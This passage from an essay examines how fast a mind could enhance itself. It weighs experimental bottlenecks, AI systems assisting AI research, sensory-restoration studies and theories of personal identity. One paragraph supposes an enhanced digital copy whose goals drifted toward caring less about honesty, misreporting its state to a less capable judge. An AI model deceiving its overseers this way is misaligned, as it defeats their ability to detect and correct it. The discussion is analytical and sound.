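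Some steps in self-improvement have to wait for an earlier result. The longest chain of such steps sets the minimum calendar time, just as the chain of neural delays sets the minimum time for a quick decision. Faster thinking lowers this minimum only if it leads to a shorter chain.

### Can thought replace experiments?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in 2008 that believers in a rapid intelligence explosion overlook this outside work. He called their mistake "thinkism", a confusion between intelligence and work. He wrote that nobody could discover how cells age just by reading all the existing literature and thinking about it, because the literature doesn't contain the necessary data. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider. Kelly accepted that researchers could simulate a cell faster than a real cell lives, but they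 would have to check the simulation against real cells, which metabolise at their usual pace. He expected a superhuman AI to speed up science significantly, but not to produce discoveries the day it arrived.

A reply titled *Think Twice* argues that a better thinker needs less evidence to reach the same conclusion. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. People had lenses for more than two thousand years before anyone made a microscope good enough to show cells. In such cases, people may have lacked an idea that faster thinkers might have supplied much sooner.

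These examples show that thought can be a bottleneck on progress for centuries, but they were picked with hindsight. Ancient inventors presumably had many other ideas that seemed as promising as a balloon but wouldn't have worked, and they could have told which were which only by building them. *Think Twice* also cites a study in which people recognised three-quarters of face images made of 12 by 14 pixels. Those images contain very little information, but the viewers had already seen thousands of faces, so they had collected most of their evidence years earlier.

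The same reply uses the Second World War as evidence that people can speed up experimental work too. Radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers all advanced rapidly within about six years, and the reply's guess is that innovation ran three or four times faster than before the war. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget paid for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium, while Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs, received about 4%. Paying for several methods at once shortened the outside work, but the project still took about three years. A fast mind with the same resources might do better, but much of its advantage would come from the resources.

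Kelly's objection is strongest for discoveries about cells, particles and other things outside the mind. Hutter's 2012 article describes a society of minds in a simulated world, where faster hardware speeds up the minds and their surroundings equally. The inhabitants would notice the speedup only by looking outside, where everything would seem to have slowed down. An experiment on their simulated world that took them a week would still take a subjective week, but might take less than a second of outside time. All their research on things inside the simulation would speed up together, but experiments on real cells would still run at their ordinary speed.

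### Editing a brain and editing a program

Some of the research on making a digital mind more capable happens inside the computer. The mind, whether a copied brain or another program, can change a copy of itself and test the copy at the same high speed. At a millionfold speed-up, an hour-long reasoning test takes 3.6 milliseconds of calendar time. A researcher who changes living brains has to wait for tissue to respond, however fast the researcher thinks.

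| Step | Changing a living brain | Changing a digital mind |
|---|---|---|
| Make the change | Drugs, surgery, gene editing or selection | Edit a copy of the program |
| Wait for the effect | Hours to decades | None, or a period of subjective time for training |
| Test ability | Calendar hours to years | The same period divided by *s* |
| Undo a mistake | Often impossible | Return to a saved copy |
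| Compare many versions | Needs many volunteers | Needs enough hardware for many copies |

This is the best answer to Kelly, but the experiments still take computing time. Suppose an improvement requires testing a thousand edited copies for one subjective month each, or about 83 subjective years in total. The tests take a calendar month on hardware that can run one mind at a thousand times human speed, and about 44 minutes if it can run one at a million times human speed. Running the copies in parallel on the same hardware takes just as long, so the number of tests per calendar day depends on how much computing power the mind has.

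AI companies already use much of their computing power for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to the final training of models it released. Many experiments also fail. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, interviewed two of the most active contributors to a public contest to shorten the training of a small language model. They had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

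A digital mind would also need to know what to change. If Sandberg and Bostrom are right that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, the resulting program would contain trillions of connection strengths and no explanation of what they do. Chalmers similarly distinguishes methods of creating intelligence that people can easily extend from methods they can't. Copying a brain belongs to the second group, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy isn't more intelligent. He thinks emulation could still help indirectly, because researchers could run the copies faster, modify them and use them to study how brains think.

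Even a successful edit might improve only some abilities. A mind can quickly check whether a change helps it solve puzzles or write faster programs, but checking for better political judgement or more talent for biology takes longer, because the answers come from the outside world. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities that help AI research from broad ones useful in the rest of the economy, and show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones. A mind that kept whichever edits raised its test scores could likewise become much better at designing software while improving little at anything else.

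Chalmers notes that step-by-step improvement could stall because a mind might reach a point where every small change makes it worse, even though much better designs exist further away. He thinks this is unlikely because a mind can change in so many directions, and adds that designers could "leap" straight to a distant design. A leap would be harder for a mind that has to keep working while it changes.

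### What an extra year of thought is worth

Thinking speed determines how many subjective years a mind can fit into a calendar year. The rate of enhancement also depends on how much the mind improves in each subjective year, and Vinge's fast dog may not improve at all, even at a million times normal speed.

People are better placed than dogs because they can study and improve their own methods, but it is less clear how far one person could go alone. Vinge guessed that a human-like mind running a million times faster would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed would be more than 57,000 subjective years, so this is hardly a severe limit. But Vinge also wrote, in an email debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), that uploads with a faster clock "would not become much greater within themselves", and that even immortality would leave them within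 the limits of their original design.

In the same debate, Hanson objected that human progress sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while the speed of neurons stayed the same, and that computers became vastly faster during the twentieth century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney answered that there might still be too little computing power to matter, and that its effect could grow suddenly once machines did more of the problem-solving. Hanson's evidence shows that speed isn't the only thing that drives progress. It gives less reason to doubt that faster people would speed up progress, because early computers sped up arithmetic and left nearly all of the thinking to humans.

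In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky tried to turn the dispute into a question about returns on investment. A mind can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, which let it think more or better in the next round. Whether the process dies out or accelerates depends on how much new ability each round adds.

Chalmers gives a case of diminishing returns in which a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a 5% gain in the next round, then 2.5%, and so on. The total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every round gives 10%, seven rounds almost double the starting level and there is no ceiling. He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he doubts that returns would shrink like this, because small differences between people seem to produce large differences in what they design.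 His example is Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, compared with an average person, who designs nothing important. The comparison is suggestive but leaves out Turing's education, his colleagues and the many gifted people who worked on problems that led nowhere. Chalmers adds that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would still have some of the effects of an explosion.

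Yudkowsky takes the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain tissue became more valuable as its wiring improved, so returns were rising. But this evidence is about survival and reproduction, and a brain that is better at finding food or allies may be no better at redesigning brains.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes faster thought from more thinkers. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves over the internet. In a discussion of his paper, Yudkowsky estimated that teams of up to about five people gain almost in proportion to their size, while much larger groups gain far less per person. A person who thinks a thousand times faster doesn't have to divide the work, explain it to colleagues or repeat what they have already tried. The effect of hiring more researchers may therefore be a poor guide to the effect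 of speeding up one of them, and probably underestimates it when the work is mainly long chains of reasoning.

### AI systems that work on AI

The use of AI systems in AI research is the closest thing to a measured example. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. By Amdahl's law, a fourfold gain is possible only if AI speeds up at least three-quarters of the work. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Human review of the code has since become the slowest step, which The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also connects to Amdahl's law. According to Mint's *AI's role in building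 AI surging?*, Anthropic calculated in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of the measured work was fully autonomous. The 26% figure depends on Claude's own judgement, since Claude rated the level of automation in a sample of about 15,000 tasks, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*.

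Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. On their rough estimates, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. The best Claude model in their comparison scored 16 points more than one from February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain, that would be only 9% a point, and 15% a point would have required more than a ninefold gain. But Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect per point to be rising, and two of them wrote in a note for METR (2026) that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. There is also some evidence that AI agents have been solving the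 easier problems first. If so, early gains may not continue at the same rate. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare the agents to a robot that picks the low-hanging apples.

Claude helps Anthropic's staff build and train its successors, as in Good's argument, but it doesn't enhance itself. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't become more capable when Anthropic released Opus 4.8.

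## How quickly a mind can absorb an increase in ability

A mind that enhances itself, unlike a succession of models, has to fit each new ability in with what it already knows. In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), a list of advice for imagining a future worth living in, Yudkowsky proposed that people should get smarter fast enough to integrate their old experiences, but not so fast that they can't integrate their new intelligence.

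The rule sets both a minimum and a maximum rate of enhancement. Yudkowsky puts no number on either, and the maximum isn't guaranteed to be higher than the minimum. He is also giving advice about living well, so someone who broke the rule might end up bored or confused but could still become more intelligent.

### Why standing still could be a problem

In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, an uploaded man called Peer has altered himself to find carving table legs satisfying, and has carved 162,329 of them. Earlier, he studied the brain for 67 years and wrote more than three hundred comic operas. In *Complex Novelty* (2008), Yudkowsky finds Peer horrifying because Peer learned nothing new from the last table leg.

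The more a mind learns, the fewer problems remain interesting to it. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube for the first time discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. They learn much less from solving a second cube. A more intelligent mind generalises better, so it runs out of new things to learn sooner. For example, a person might find a four-dimensional version of the cube new and strange, while a more intelligent mind would recognise it as essentially the same problem.

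Yudkowsky explained in an earlier essay, *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), why this needn't end in boredom. A chimpanzee can't understand the cube. Each gain in intelligence makes some problems trivial but brings others within reach, and he thinks the new set is larger than the old one. He suspects that the supply of interesting problems grows exponentially as intelligence grows linearly, but says he doesn't have the mathematics to prove it. His main evidence is a single comparison, between apes and humans.

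*Complex Novelty* uses the busy beaver problem to suggest that new insights never run out. The problem is to find the longest time that a simple computing machine of a given size can run before it stops. No single method gives the answer for every size, so larger machines must keep doing something new. Mathematicians had proved the answers for the first four sizes when Yudkowsky wrote, and they proved the fifth, 47,176,870 steps, in 2024. Yudkowsky admits that the argument is only suggestive, since the behaviour of a slightly larger machine can be new without being interesting.

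Yudkowsky derives his minimum rate of growth from memory, though boredom also gives a mind a reason to keep growing. He expects that a mind of fixed power would slowly fill with disconnected memories and would need broader concepts to tie them together. The psychologist Alexander Luria described something similar in Solomon Shereshevsky, a Russian whose memory he studied for about thirty years. Shereshevsky could repeat lists he had heard fifteen years earlier, but vivid mental images kept distracting him from the meaning of what he read. Other people forget most of what happens to them, so his case is weak evidence of what a long life would do to them.

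A living person is unlikely to run out of storage. Even if the brain could store only a hundredth of what Zheng and Meister estimated, a person memorising 10 bits a second would need about 16,000 years to fill it. A mind running a million times faster would fill the same storage six days after starting up, so it might have to expand its memory or learn to forget more by then.

### Why growing too fast could do harm

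Yudkowsky argues for a maximum on the grounds that evolution tuned each part of the brain to work with the other parts as they are, so changing one part can upset the rest. His main example is Williams syndrome, a condition in which people lack a stretch of chromosome 7. They are unusually friendly to strangers and talk fluently, but struggle with puzzles about shapes. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggested that the frontal cortex has too much influence in these people because it stays near its normal size while the back of the brain is smaller. Yudkowsky takes this as a warning against assuming that a larger frontal cortex would simply make a person more intelligent.

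Williams syndrome is a weaker example than it seems, because children with the condition usually start talking late and their language is good mainly in comparison with their spatial skills. The missing genes also affect the heart and other organs, so the balance between brain regions may explain only part of the condition.

Yudkowsky's more general point, which doesn't depend on this, is that evolution has tested the brain only within a narrow range of conditions, and each alteration moves it further outside that range. A brain might tolerate one change but fail after the fifth, because the earlier ones had used up its ability to compensate. Brains can compensate for a great deal, which is how many people relearn to speak after a stroke. But relearning takes months, and a second change might arrive before the brain has finished adjusting to the first.

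*31 Laws of Fun* also recommends changing a person's surroundings before changing their mind, and then preferring small mental changes to big ones. This restricts the size of each step, which isn't the same as restricting the rate. If a mind can safely gain at most *d* in one step and must then wait at least a time *w*, its rate of enhancement can't exceed

*d* / *w*

If a mind did not have to wait between small increases in ability, it could go through any number of them in immediate succession. The length of the wait therefore matters as much as the size of each increase.

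### When people can safely change evolution's settings

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest judging whether a proposed enhancement is likely to backfire by asking why humans haven't already evolved it. They call this question the evolutionary optimality challenge, and discuss several answers that would make an enhancement look promising.

The conditions that limited brain size may have changed since the brain evolved. A newborn's brain uses about 60% of the body's energy, so a brain that needed more could easily have been fatal when food was scarce. The width of the birth canal also limited the size of a baby's head. People in rich countries now have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. A treatment that made the brain grow slightly more before birth, or for slightly longer afterwards, would therefore pass the test.

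People also want things that evolution didn't favour. Contraception clearly benefits many users, although it defeats the purpose for which sex evolved. Mathematical ability may similarly be worth more to a person today than it ever was for reproductive success.

In other cases evolution may have lacked the time or the means. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation with a 0.1% reproductive advantage needs about 230,000 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Some improvements would also require materials that living things can't make. Electronic circuits are an example, so the fact that minds didn't evolve to run on them is little reason to doubt that doing so would be an improvement. A drug that lets people sleep less is more doubtful, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions.

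If nobody can find a good answer, Bostrom and Sandberg advise great caution and a careful search for subtle side effects. They intend the test to complement clinical trials. People can use it to choose between enhancements, but not to decide how long to wait between them. The test is also only as reliable as the evolutionary explanation behind it, and they accept that researchers may find several plausible but conflicting explanations.

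Speeding up every part of a brain by the same factor should cause less trouble than enlarging one region, because the parts would stay in sync with one another. Only their timing relative to the outside world would change.

### Learning to hear and see

Nobody has raised a healthy adult's intelligence far enough to measure how long the adjustment takes. The nearest evidence comes from people who gain or regain a sense. A cochlear implant bypasses damaged cells in the inner ear and stimulates the auditory nerve. When an audiologist switches it on, some time after surgery, the brain suddenly receives a large amount of unfamiliar input.

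*Longitudinal adaptations in neural and behavioral systems following hearing restoration* (Mo, Alain and Dimitrijevic, 2026) followed 19 new users for a year after activation. It tested how well they understood sentences and recorded their brains' electrical activity while they listened to one audiobook and ignored others. The fastest gains came in the first three months. Understanding of speech in noise levelled off by about six months, as did how strongly brain activity followed the chosen audiobook. Understanding of speech in a quiet room and the ability to pick out one voice when others came from different directions were still improving at twelve months.

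Larger studies used a simpler test that asked people to repeat single words. *Outcomes for a clinically representative cohort of hearing-impaired adults* reports scores for more than a hundred adults, and *Long-Term Auditory, Tinnitus, and Psychological Outcomes After Cochlear Implantation in Single-Sided Deafness* covers people who were deaf in one ear. *Candidacy for Cochlear Implantation in Prelingual Profoundly Deaf Adult Patients* describes 34 adults who had been deaf since before they learned to talk. The table gives the average share of words that each study's participants got right. Because the tests differed, the changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows.

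| Group | Before | 3 months | 6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with hearing loss | 10% | 48% | 55% | – | – |
| Adults deaf in one ear | 1% | – | 53% | 61% | 62% |
| Adults deaf since before learning to talk | 8% | – | – | 36% | About the same |

Individuals vary widely in how quickly they adapt. *Preliminary Evidence to Support a De-Escalated Cochlear Implant Programming Paradigm*, a review, cites a study in which cochlear implant users took a median of 2.9 months to reach their plateau. The middle half took between less than one month and nine months.

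Results varied most among the adults who had been deaf since before they learned to talk. After a year, 15 of the 34 got at least half the words right, but eight recognised none. Scores then stayed the same for up to ten years, so slow learning doesn't explain the poor results. These adults had probably missed the period in childhood when learning to understand speech is easiest.

People who gain sight late show a similar mixture of slow learning and permanent limits. *Recalibrating vision-for-action requires years after sight restoration from congenital cataracts* (Senna, Piller and colleagues, 2022) tested 20 young Ethiopians who were born with dense cataracts in both eyes and had them surgically removed between the ages of 5 and 19. They pointed at a target while wearing prism goggles that shifted their view sideways by about 11 degrees. Sighted people soon correct for the shift, and point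 too far the other way when the goggles come off.

Senna and colleagues combined these two effects in a score from 0, for no adjustment, to 1, for complete adjustment. The patients averaged 0.30 and sighted people of the same ages 0.69. Sighted people looking through a filter that blurred their vision to the patients' level averaged 0.57, so blurred sight explained only part of the difference. Patients didn't improve in the first few days after surgery, but those retested after 4 to 16 months had improved. The fitted curve reaches the blurred-vision group's level at about two years, but the patients differed so much that this figure is very uncertain.

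Other abilities return sooner or never fully return. *Learning to see after early and extended blindness*, a review of earlier studies, found good evidence that patients can perceive colours and simple shapes and recognise the movement of a living body. They have lasting difficulty detecting faint contrasts and combining signals about motion, and probably recognising individual faces. The sharpness of their sight depended more on how long they had been blind than on how long it had been since the operation.

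The timing of the blindness matters too. *An electrophysiological biomarker for the classification of cataract-reversal patients* explains that each extra week without clear vision in the first three or four months of life causes a lasting loss of sharpness in a child's sight. Children whose cataracts develop later can end up with nearly normal vision.

Neither more practice nor faster thinking would make up for all the learning a brain missed during a critical period. A mind might first need a change that makes the brain easier to reshape. Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues (2002) made a similar change in adult rats by dissolving a mesh of molecules around neurons in the visual cortex. The cortex again responded to altered vision as a young rat's does.

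### Deep brain stimulation

Cochlear implants and cataract surgery change what reaches the mind. Deep brain stimulation sends regular electrical pulses through electrodes inside the brain. It is most often used to treat Parkinson's disease, but it can also affect mood and motivation. *Weak transhumanism* (Brennan, 2023) cites research on patients who feel unlike themselves and can't tell whether a new trait comes from them or from the device. Friends and relatives sometimes also notice the change.

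Michael Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before the operation and again 18 to 24 months after it. The patients moved much better and reported a better quality of life. But 17 of 24 couples had marital conflicts, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had worked before the operation went back to work. Some patients said they felt like strangers to themselves. The study had no comparison group, and sudden relief from a long illness could strain a marriage even without a change in personality.

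Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2018) later searched more than 1,500 articles for evidence that the treatment changes people's personality or sense of self. They found many philosophical discussions but very few studies that measured such a change. It is therefore uncertain how often patients feel estranged from themselves.

Even well-documented changes may have little to do with speed. Albert Leentjens and colleagues (2004) described a 62-year-old man who became manic when his deep brain stimulation was on. When it was off, he was rational but so disabled that he needed constant nursing. In that rational state, he chose to keep the stimulation on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The stimulation itself caused the mania, so raising the current more gradually might only have delayed it.

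Brennan thinks people who choose enhancement would cope better than patients do. A patient wants relief from symptoms and may find a change of character an unwelcome surprise, whereas someone who seeks a cognitive change can prepare for it. He draws on research showing that expectations and surroundings affect a person's experience of psychedelic drugs, and recommends psychological support before and after an enhancement. He accepts that nobody yet has the data to test this. Preparation could make a change less shocking, but it probably wouldn't have prevented the Dutch patient's mania.

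### From repair to enhancement

Most adults who get a cochlear implant already know a language and have heard it spoken. They have to match a new signal to words they know, which is easier than acquiring an ability that no human has ever had. A few months therefore looks like a low estimate for adapting to a large enhancement. But an implant transmits much less detail than a healthy ear, and part of the delay comes from learning to understand a poor signal. Engineers might design an enhancement that is much easier to use.

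People who gain sight late come closer to gaining a new ability, but they often have damaged eyes as well as a visual system that developed without clear images. People who have deep brain stimulation are ill, and their doctors usually change their medication at the same time. None of these groups gained abilities beyond the normal human range, so we can't use the figures to estimate how many IQ points a person could absorb in a year.

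Cochlear implants give some idea of what happens when a change comes faster than the brain can absorb it. Users receive the new input all at once, and their hearing is usually poor but improving for a few months. Few of them become deeply confused or lose abilities they had before. For the senses, at least, changing faster than the brain can adjust seems mostly to delay the benefit. Changes to mood or motivation are riskier, and enhancing reasoning might have either kind of effect.

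No study has compared a group given an enhancement all at once with a group given the same enhancement in small steps. Without that comparison, nobody can separate the effect of a change's speed from the effect of its size.

### Which clock the adjustment runs on

A mind absorbs a new ability partly by practising, reflecting and reorganising its memories. In a living brain, these processes depend on cells that work at a fixed pace. In an emulation, the computer would also simulate the relevant changes in those cells, so they would speed up along with the thinking. If a mind needed twenty subjective years to adjust to a large enhancement, about as long as a human takes to grow up, it would need about 7.3 days of clock time at a thousandfold speed-up. This is an inference from what subjective time means, and no one has tested it.

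Some adjustment has to involve the outside world, so Amdahl's law applies to adjustment as it does to research. If the twenty subjective years had to be followed by one calendar year among other people, the adjustment would take a year and a week at a thousandfold speed-up. Increasing the speed-up to a millionfold would save only about a week.

How quickly a mind adapts to a new ability can depend heavily on the outside world, as with cochlear implants. At a thousandfold speed-up, six months of learning to listen would take four and a half hours, provided the speech was sped up equally. Recordings could be played that fast, but a living person speaking 160 words a minute would produce one word every six subjective minutes, too slowly for anyone to learn to follow a conversation.

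Other people also have to adjust. *Scholastic status of congenitally blind children following sight surgery* describes Indian children who gained their sight through the Project Prakash programme. Regular schools turned several of them away because they still saw poorly and weren't familiar with print. Even if the children had learned to see much faster, they might still have had to wait for a school to accept them. An enhanced person's family and colleagues would likewise need calendar time to get used to the change, and the feedback from friends that Brennan recommends would arrive at the friends' pace.

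A fast mind with equally fast companions could do much of its social adjustment at its own speed. If it lived among ordinary people, it would have to wait for them or manage without their help.

### Testing changes on copies

A digital mind could try an enhancement on a copy before changing the original. This would be better than an ordinary clinical trial in one respect, because an unchanged copy of the same person could serve as the control. Observing a copy for fifty subjective years would take about 18 days at a thousandfold speed-up.

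Copies would be especially useful for finding changes that are safe alone but harmful together. Ten enhancements can form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of any size. With enough hardware to run 1,023 copies at once, each at a thousand times human speed, researchers could test every combination for a subjective year in less than nine hours.

Many copies could also reveal a rare fault. If 300 of them lived through varied conditions and none went wrong, the chance of that fault under similar conditions would probably be below 1%, because with a 1% chance, all 300 would avoid it only about 5% of the time. Putting all 300 through identical conditions would reveal far less, since they might all avoid the fault for the same reason.

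The search would miss any fault that took longer to appear than the test lasted. Yudkowsky warns that some kinds of madness might develop that slowly. A copy that spent fifty subjective years in a simulated room wouldn't reveal how the enhanced person would treat old friends, unless the simulation included convincing versions of them. Without them, the copy would have to meet the real friends in calendar time.

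Small changes in goals would be harder still to detect. A copy that now cared slightly less about honesty might report that it was very happy with the enhancement. An unchanged copy could judge the enhanced one, and comparing each version with the first saved copy as well as the most recent one would help expose gradual drift. But the judge would be less intelligent than the enhanced copy and might be unable to tell a better argument from a more persuasive one.

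If a test went badly, somebody would also have to decide what to do with the failed copy. Restoring the saved version might amount to losing the memory of a bad day, or it might mean ending the life of someone who had lived for fifty subjective years.

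## Whether a person survives rapid enhancement

Trying an enhancement on a copy helps the original only if the original would survive the same change. Aristotle gave a reason to doubt that it would in his *Ethics*. We wish our friends the best, and being a god seems best, so it seems we should wish our friends to become gods. But if becoming a god turned a friend into someone else, fulfilling the wish would replace the friend with a god. Aristotle concluded that we should wish a friend only the greatest good a human being can have.

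In 2008 Walker turned this remark into an objection to radical cognitive enhancement. He replaced the friend with oneself and the god with a posthuman, a being whose abilities go far beyond anything people can now reach. On this argument, someone who wants to become posthuman is wishing for their own destruction, even if every atom of their body ends up in the result. They could still consistently wish to be as clever as the cleverest human. Walker points out that we don't need a theory of identity to accept that some changes are too great to survive, such as scientists building a giant bacterium out of all the molecules in your body.

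If the objection holds, the right to alter your own body doesn't cover rapid enhancement, because that right covers only changes you survive. Walker had argued that experiments on consenting adults are less troubling than experiments on embryos, which can't consent. But if the adult ceases to exist, the resulting posthuman didn't consent either, and that moral difference disappears.

### Gradualism and a possible exception

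Walker suspects that we find Aristotle's example persuasive partly because we imagine the friend turning into a god in an instant. If the friend grew wiser over decades, too slowly for anyone to notice day to day, we might be less inclined to say that he had ceased to exist. A fertilised egg changes at least as much in becoming an adult. This is the case for gradualism, which Walker says would at worst slow the path to becoming posthuman without closing it. If adding too many neurons at once would end a person's existence, surgeons could add them a few at a time. People could then claim a right to a series of small upgrades that led to the same result, though not to an overnight one.

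Walker doesn't say how slowly enhancement must proceed for a person to survive it. Friends' day-to-day impressions are a poor guide, since friends might notice a new haircut but miss the loss of a hundred memories.

He also doubts that gradualism is true, and imagines a species that would be an exception. *Homo lamarkian*, a close relative of ours, lives on an isolated island in the South Pacific. Its babies look like human babies until they are two days old, when they turn overnight into what look like human adults. They are then fluent in their language and know their culture, because their DNA somehow encodes both. Walker asks whether the islanders would be wrong to say that the adult is the same individual as the baby. He notes that caterpillars also change abruptly, and suggests that it may help to picture the islanders, or a patient receiving extra neurons, inside a large cocoon.

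If the islanders are right, survival doesn't require gradual change. But they gain their minds overnight as two-day-old babies, with hardly any memories, plans or settled traits to lose. An adult who became posthuman overnight would already have a mind, which the change might overwrite. The example is good evidence that a living organism can survive sudden change, but weaker evidence that a person with forty years of memories can.

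A critic might reply that the islanders grow up naturally, following their genes, whereas technology would impose the posthuman's change from outside. Walker answers that what is natural doesn't settle what ought to happen. People already decide in part who they will become when they choose their education, friends and politics, and he thinks a free decision could take the place of the caterpillar's genetic programme. This may show that using technology to change oneself isn't wrong, but it doesn't show that the person survives the change, because people can also freely choose things that kill them.

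Some things can't survive a great change at any speed. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) contrasts a butterfly with a painting. The egg, caterpillar, chrysalis and butterfly are stages in the life of one organism. If an artist paints over a self-portrait until it becomes a portrait of his father, the self-portrait no longer exists, although the two pictures look far more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly do. Walker's argument works if people are like butterflies in this respect, but he needs a reason to think they are.

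### Two meanings of identity

Part of the worry may come from an ambiguity in the word "identity". DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, distinguishes numerical identity, being one and the same being at two different times, from narrative identity, a person's sense of who they are, including the values, roles and relationships at the centre of their life story. A teenager who asks "Who am I?" is usually asking about narrative identity. Only the loss of numerical identity would mean that someone had ceased to exist.

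DeGrazia thinks that confusing numerical identity with narrative identity leads people to exaggerate what enhancement would do. The philosopher Walter Glannon suggested that gene therapy for cognitive or emotional disorders could alter a patient's identity, because it acts directly on the mental states that make up a person. DeGrazia replies that the patient would still remember life before treatment and keep most of their intentions and attitudes. Enhancement might well change how people see themselves, but so does getting fit or mastering a skill. The Parkinson's patients who said they felt like strangers to themselves were describing a disturbance of narrative identity, and rapid change could plausibly cause more such disturbances.

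Whether the speed of enhancement could threaten numerical identity depends on the theory of identity. On the biological approach, which DeGrazia favours, a human being exists for as long as the organism stays alive, even in a permanent coma. Someone whose intelligence doubled in a second would survive if their body did, so this approach sets no speed limit on enhancing a living brain.

Parfit retells an argument by the philosopher Bernard Williams that supports the same conclusion. Suppose a surgeon is about to operate on you while you are conscious and in pain. He says that during the operation he will erase your memories, then give you Napoleon's memories, and finally give you Napoleon's character. None of this seems to be a reason to stop dreading the pain. If you would be right to dread all of the pain, you would survive a sudden and complete change of mind, as long as your brain stayed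 alive.

### Connectedness and continuity

Psychological theories of identity are the natural place to look for a speed limit, because they make survival depend on links between a person's earlier and later mental states. John Locke held that you are the person whose experiences you remember. Thomas Reid raised a problem for this view in 1785. In his example, a boy is flogged at school for robbing an orchard, grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, and the general remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the flogging. On Locke's view, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the general isn't the boy. That is impossible, because if *A* is the same person as *B* and *B* is the same person as *C*, then *A* must be the same person as *C*.

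Parfit solves this by separating two relations. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having the same belief, desire or character trait. It comes in degrees, since two days of a life may share thousands of these links or only one. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness. In an earlier essay, Parfit (1973) gives the example of a forgotten day. You may have no memory links with that day, but you still have continuity of memory with it if on every day since you remembered the day before. Similarly, Reid's general doesn't remember the flogging, but a chain of memories still joins him to the boy who was flogged.

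For the chain to work as a test of survival, Parfit requires that the links over any day number at least half of those that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people. He admits that no precise figure is plausible, because connectedness comes in degrees, and offers half as a level that is clearly enough. A later person is then the same person as an earlier one if a chain of this strength connects them, the chain has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is connected to the earlier person in the same way.

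This can be applied to enhancement step by step. If each step destroys a share *x* of whatever links remain from the start, the share left after *n* steps is

(1 − *x*)ⁿ

If each step destroys 5% of the remaining links, 51% are left after 13 steps and 49% after 14. With fewer than half the links left, the person at the end is not strongly connected to the person at the beginning. But at one step a day, the person keeps 95% of the links from each day to the next, so the chain of strong connections is unbroken and the person survives.

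Parfit's threshold would allow much faster change than this. Suppose someone loses half their links every day and forms enough new memories and plans to replace them. Each day just meets the threshold, so by the letter of the criterion the person survives, even though less than 1% of the links to the first day remain after a week and about 0.1% after ten days.

This threshold is a very loose speed limit. If an ordinary adult takes ten years to lose half their links to an earlier self, it allows losses about 3,650 times as fast. It also makes survival depend oddly on scheduling. Two operations that each destroyed 40% of a patient's links would together leave 36% of them. The patient might not survive having both in one morning but would survive having them more than a day apart.

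Parfit's threshold also limits only how many links a person loses. Someone who woke up with a far greater talent for mathematics, and with every memory, plan and trait intact, would have lost none. In practice a large gain in intelligence would probably cause some losses, because people drop beliefs when they see the flaws in them and abandon plans that now look foolish. Nobody has measured how many links a person would lose for each IQ point gained, so the threshold can't give even a rough maximum rate of enhancement.

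The cause of a change could matter more than its speed. Under the narrow version of Parfit's criterion, a psychological link counts only if it has its normal cause. He says that someone's character wouldn't be continuous if direct tampering with the brain changed it in radical and unwanted ways, but he allows for some deliberate changes of character. A chosen enhancement would be a borderline case, however slowly it happened. Parfit prefers the two wider versions, one of which accepts any reliable cause and the other any cause at all. He compares an abnormal cause to an artificial eye that gives a blind person the same visual experiences as a natural one, which he thinks is just as good as seeing even if we refuse to call it that.

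### Which kind of day

Parfit was writing about living people, for whom a subjective day and a calendar day are the same length. For a mind on faster hardware they differ, so it matters a great deal which one his test uses. A mind running a million times faster lives through more than 2,700 subjective years in a calendar day. If it forgot things and changed its opinions as people do, it would probably lose most of its links in that time, and so fail a test based on calendar days every day, even without an enhancement.

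A subjective day makes more sense than a calendar day for measuring a fast mind's psychological links. New experiences, forgetting and changes of mind weaken those links, and a fast mind goes through more of all three in a calendar day. Parfit's threshold also compares the links over a day with the normal number, which comes from people who live one subjective day per calendar day.

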